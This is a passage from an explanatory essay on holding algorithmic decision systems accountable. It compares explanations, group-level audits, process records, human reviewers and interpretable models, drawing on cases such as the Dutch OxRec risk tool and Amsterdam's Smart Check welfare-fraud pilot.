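The opposite objection is that explanations are not enough. In a 2016 article, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticised the assumption that people who can see a system can also govern it. Robodebt is a clear counterexample, since the public understood its flaw for about three years before the government abandoned the scheme. Cobbe and colleagues quote Ananny and Crawford's advice to "hold systems accountable by looking across them", which means studying the people, rules and institutions around a model as well as its inner workings. They also cite the article's warnings that transparency can do harm and that a description of a system goes out of date as the system changes.

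Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that people who ask for an explanation often hope to judge by intuition whether a rule makes sense. But a model can find real patterns that nobody expected, and intuition can't reliably distinguish these from mistakes. Selbst, quoted by the training organisation Skills4Good AI, says that evaluating a model's justification means asking about "the institutional and subjective process behind its development". Developers and their employers should therefore document the policy decisions and trade-offs they made.

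The toy rule is completely readable, but it doesn't show why debt counts three times. The weight might come from repayment data, from a manager's dislike of borrowers with other loans, or from a formula the lender copied from a competitor. Ana could reproduce every one of the lender's scores and still not know where the weight came from.

### Disparities that no single explanation reveals

Suppose 100 homeowners and 100 tenants apply to the toy lender. They all earn 30, owe 4 and would repay, and their files are accurate. They therefore score 60 − 12 = 48 before the lender adds their years at the same address, and they need two years to reach 50. Tenants move more often:

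| Applicants | At their address for two years or more | At their address for one year | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 homeowners | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 100 tenants | 60 | 40 | 40% |

All fifty people the lender refuses get the same letter. It lists an income of 30, a debt of 4 and one year at the address, for a score of 49, and states that one more year at the address would have been enough. Every letter is true and complete. The rule has no input for renting, so a homeowner and a tenant with the same three figures must get the same explanation if the lender uses the same method and comparison group for both. The lender wrongly refuses tenants four times as often as homeowners, but the only way to discover this is to count the wrongful refusals in each group.

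But the letters, unlike the counts, show what causes the gap. Someone who has both can see that the points given for staying at one address are keeping out tenants who would have repaid.

The example assumes that everyone would have repaid, but a real lender can't know this about the people it refuses. It could estimate how many would have repaid by approving a small random sample of them, though some of those loans would go bad. Without such data, an auditor can more easily compare how often each group is refused than how often each is wrongly refused.

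A test can also measure the wrong thing. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes a 2019 study of an algorithm that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted future health costs, but less had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. A closer measure of need would have raised their share of the patients picked for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. Checking the algorithm's predictions against actual costs would not have exposed the problem, because it predicted costs competently. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to ask who set a system's goals, who benefits from it and who can contest its results.

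### What auditors can find with different kinds of access

An auditor who can only submit invented applications can test whether changing one input changes the decision. An auditor who also has outcomes for each group can find gaps like the one between tenants and homeowners. Access to the code lets the auditor check whether the system calculates what its designers intended. To find the stranger's debt in Ana's file, an auditor would need individual records and a source outside the lender's system to check them against, such as a bank statement.

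Journalists at Lighthouse Reports worked under an arrangement between these levels when they investigated a welfare-fraud model in Amsterdam. The city gave them its code and documentation, but data protection law prevented it from sharing records about individuals. Instead, the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned totals broken down by characteristics such as gender, age, nationality and parenthood. This protected applicants' privacy, but the journalists had to trust the city to report the totals truthfully. They saw no sign of false numbers, although the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Other authorities had done much less. Rotterdam said it had never run code to test whether its own fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

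A narrow audit can make a discriminatory tool look fair. New York City requires bias audits of some automated hiring tools. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports a Stanford study which found that hiring tools can pass such audits and still discriminate by race and role. This could happen, for example, if an audit pools different jobs. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 white applicants for warehouse work, and the reverse for office work. Overall it selects 100 of 200 from each group, so an audit of the totals would find no difference.

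An auditor with deeper access can find errors in a tool's formulas, as a Dutch inspection published in February 2026 did. The country's probation service uses OxRec, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, to help it advise prosecutors and judges. According to Security Management's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*, the justice inspectorate found that OxRec contained swapped formulas and had never predicted this risk properly. The inspectorate calculated that about a quarter of the advice had misjudged the risk. In written answers to the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament, the government cited the inspectorate's separate figures of about 21% of cases for reoffending in general and 6% for violent reoffending.

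A list of the factors behind an OxRec score would probably not have exposed this error. The list could have contained only relevant factors and matched the software exactly, because the software was wrong. To find the error, someone had to compare the software with the formulas it was supposed to use.

The inspectorate also raised a problem that correcting the formulas would not solve. OxRec uses people's income and a score for their neighbourhood, which may discriminate indirectly, according to a further set of answers to the Tweede Kamer (2026). The government replied that such distinctions can be lawful under strict conditions and that the probation service was investigating them. The service paused OxRec on 12 February 2026. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, the Dutch justice ministry, planned to reintroduce it after repairs because it considered the tool efficient and consistent,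 though a tool can also apply a wrong formula consistently.

### Records of the whole process

Cobbe and colleagues propose making the whole process reviewable, from the decision to commission a system to any later investigation. They divide it into four stages and recommend deciding at each one who may have to answer to whom, and what information that will require. For the toy lender, the records might include:

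| Stage | What the lender could record | What a reviewer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Why it wanted a score and which risks it considered | Whether anyone asked how the rule would affect people who move often |
| Model building | Where the data came from and which weights it tried | Why debt counts three times |
| Decision-making | Ana's figures and their source, the version of the rule, and what the clerk did | Whether the current rule produced her 44, and whether the clerk looked at her file |
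| Investigation | Complaints, audits and the changes that followed | Whether the credit bureau had mixed up customers before |

The idea comes from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. That law imposes no general duty to give reasons. Courts examine how an official reached a decision, including whether the official considered everything relevant, ignored everything irrelevant and had the facts right. A judge who applied this approach to Ana's refusal could object to the false debt without understanding the model. Cobbe and colleagues think the same broad view of a decision would work for both public bodies and private companies, though they don't want to hold companies to the legal standards for public bodies.

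The records have to show what people did, because practice often departs from the manual. A lender's procedures may require a clerk to review every refusal, while a log shows that the clerk spent four seconds on each one. An explanation of the model would cover neither the required review nor the time spent on it.

Records also have drawbacks. They take up storage, they can expose sensitive information about vulnerable people, and police or intelligence agencies may want them. Cobbe and colleagues therefore advise against recording everything. A log also cannot replace an explanation for Ana, who needs a few figures in a letter, not the minutes of the meeting that approved the model. And because a false debt looks the same in the records as a true one, someone who knows the facts has to read them to find the error.

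### Reviewers who can reverse a decision

A person with the power to overturn a refusal can give Ana a different decision, which no explanation, test or record can do. While staff in Idaho still had that power, they raised most of the budgets they reconsidered. But a reviewer who starts from the system's output may simply follow it. Buijsman therefore recommends that people make decisions independently and use AI for other parts of the work.

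One of Buijsman's examples is a health insurer whose system scores claims. The insurer automatically pays claims that score high enough and sends the rest to employees, who decide without help from the system. The employees treat these as complicated cases and approve a sizeable share. Every rejection comes from an employee who can give reasons for it, so nobody has to explain the system's score. A hospital can similarly use a system to suggest tests for a patient who may have sepsis, and let doctors make the diagnosis from the results.

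If the toy lender copied the insurer, it would approve everyone with at least 50 points and give Ana's application to a loan officer who couldn't see her score of 44. The officer might guess that she was under review because her score was low. He would also repeat the system's mistake if he used the same file and didn't check the recorded debt against her bank letter. Independent reviewers can correct bad judgment more easily than bad data, unless they have another source of information or ask the applicant.

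Letting people appeal decisions may do little to make them accept a system. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI and didn't change their basic rejection of it. This isn't a reason to withhold appeals, because their purpose is to correct decisions.

### Models simple enough to read

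In a 2019 article, Cynthia Rudin proposed the more direct solution of using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones. As Leonelli summarises her objection, explanations produced afterwards are unstable and often unfaithful to the model, and they don't guarantee accountability. If the model is as simple as the toy rule, the lender can show people the rule itself instead of an approximation.

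People who can read a model may also notice mistakes that accuracy tests miss. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide who needed intensive care could have sent home asthma patients who needed it. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight for asthma and change it. A test designed for intensive care decisions might also have caught the problem, but only if somebody had already suspected it.

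Researchers disagree about how much accuracy is lost by using simple models. Babic and colleagues favour simple models where they work, but note that one as accurate as a complex model can be hard to find and may not exist, especially for images and text. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Leonelli thinks many institutions can no longer follow Rudin's advice to use simple models, because a decision tree can't replace a language model. That is true of tasks such as reading an applicant's letter, but a lender that scores income, debt and years at an address can still choose a simple model. If it uses a complex one, it should have to show what it gains.

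A readable model helps only if someone reads it. OxRec's formulas were in the wrong places, even though the model is so close to ordinary statistics that Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) use it in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* to ask where traditional statistics ends and AI begins.

### Amsterdam's readable fraud model

Amsterdam tried to combine nearly all of these safeguards. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Investigations can involve bank statements, interviews and home visits, and the city found no wrongdoing in more than half of them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that officials hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the applications with errors and save €2.4 million a year.

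The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each input. It works like the toy rule, except that each contribution can follow a curve instead of using a fixed weight. Smart Check used 15 inputs, including applicants' assets, their earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It left out nationality, gender and age, and flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56. In its entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, the city listed the kinds of data involved and promised that staff could see which data had led to a flag. One employee would check each flag, another would investigate, and a third would make the final decision.

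This openness had some effect before any testing. The Participation Council, an advisory group that included welfare recipients, got the city to drop some inputs, including age. The council still opposed the project and in March 2022 asked the city to stop. It argued that checking everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

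Its first tests used recent applications, and the results had no consequences for applicants. They showed that the model was biased against people without Dutch nationality, although nationality wasn't an input. The size of the gap, and even its direction, depended on the question, as figures from Lighthouse Reports show:

| Question about the original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
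|---|---|---|
| What share of all applicants did it flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| What share of all applicants did it wrongly flag? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Of those who needed no investigation, what share did it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Of those it flagged, what share needed no investigation? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. When groups differ in how many applications need investigating, an imperfect model generally can't equalise all four measures. Suppose 10 of 100 applications from one group need investigating, and 30 of 100 from another. A model catches 60% of these in both groups and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. It makes 6 correct and 18 wrong flags in the first group, and 18 correct and 14 wrong flags in the second. Applicants who did nothing wrong are equally likely to be flagged in both groups, yet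 75% of the flags in the first group are wrong, compared with 44% in the second.

The city decided to equalise the second measure in the table, the share of each group wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This was a value judgment that no explanation of the model could have supplied. The city then reweighted the training data, giving more weight to Western applicants whose applications had needed investigation and to non-Western applicants whose applications hadn't, and less weight to the others. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But Lighthouse Reports later found that the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't checked, had grown.

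In the spring and summer of 2023, the city tried the new model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the city had hoped, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had also reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Some of this may be due to chance in a pilot of that size.

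Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, because more than half of the past cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. The reversed bias was harder to account for, even though anyone with access could read every part of the model. Someone who reads the formula can see how the model turns an application into a score, but can't tell from it who will apply next year or how often the model will be wrong about them.

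In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm the pilot had shown to be heavily biased. Staff had wanted about another year to improve it. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy.

Testing gave the city strong enough evidence to stop the project, which the explanations had not. The city could act on that evidence because it had chosen a measure of fairness in advance and had an official with the authority to end the project. But it then returned to using caseworkers, whose decisions, according to its tests, were biased against women and Dutch applicants. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.
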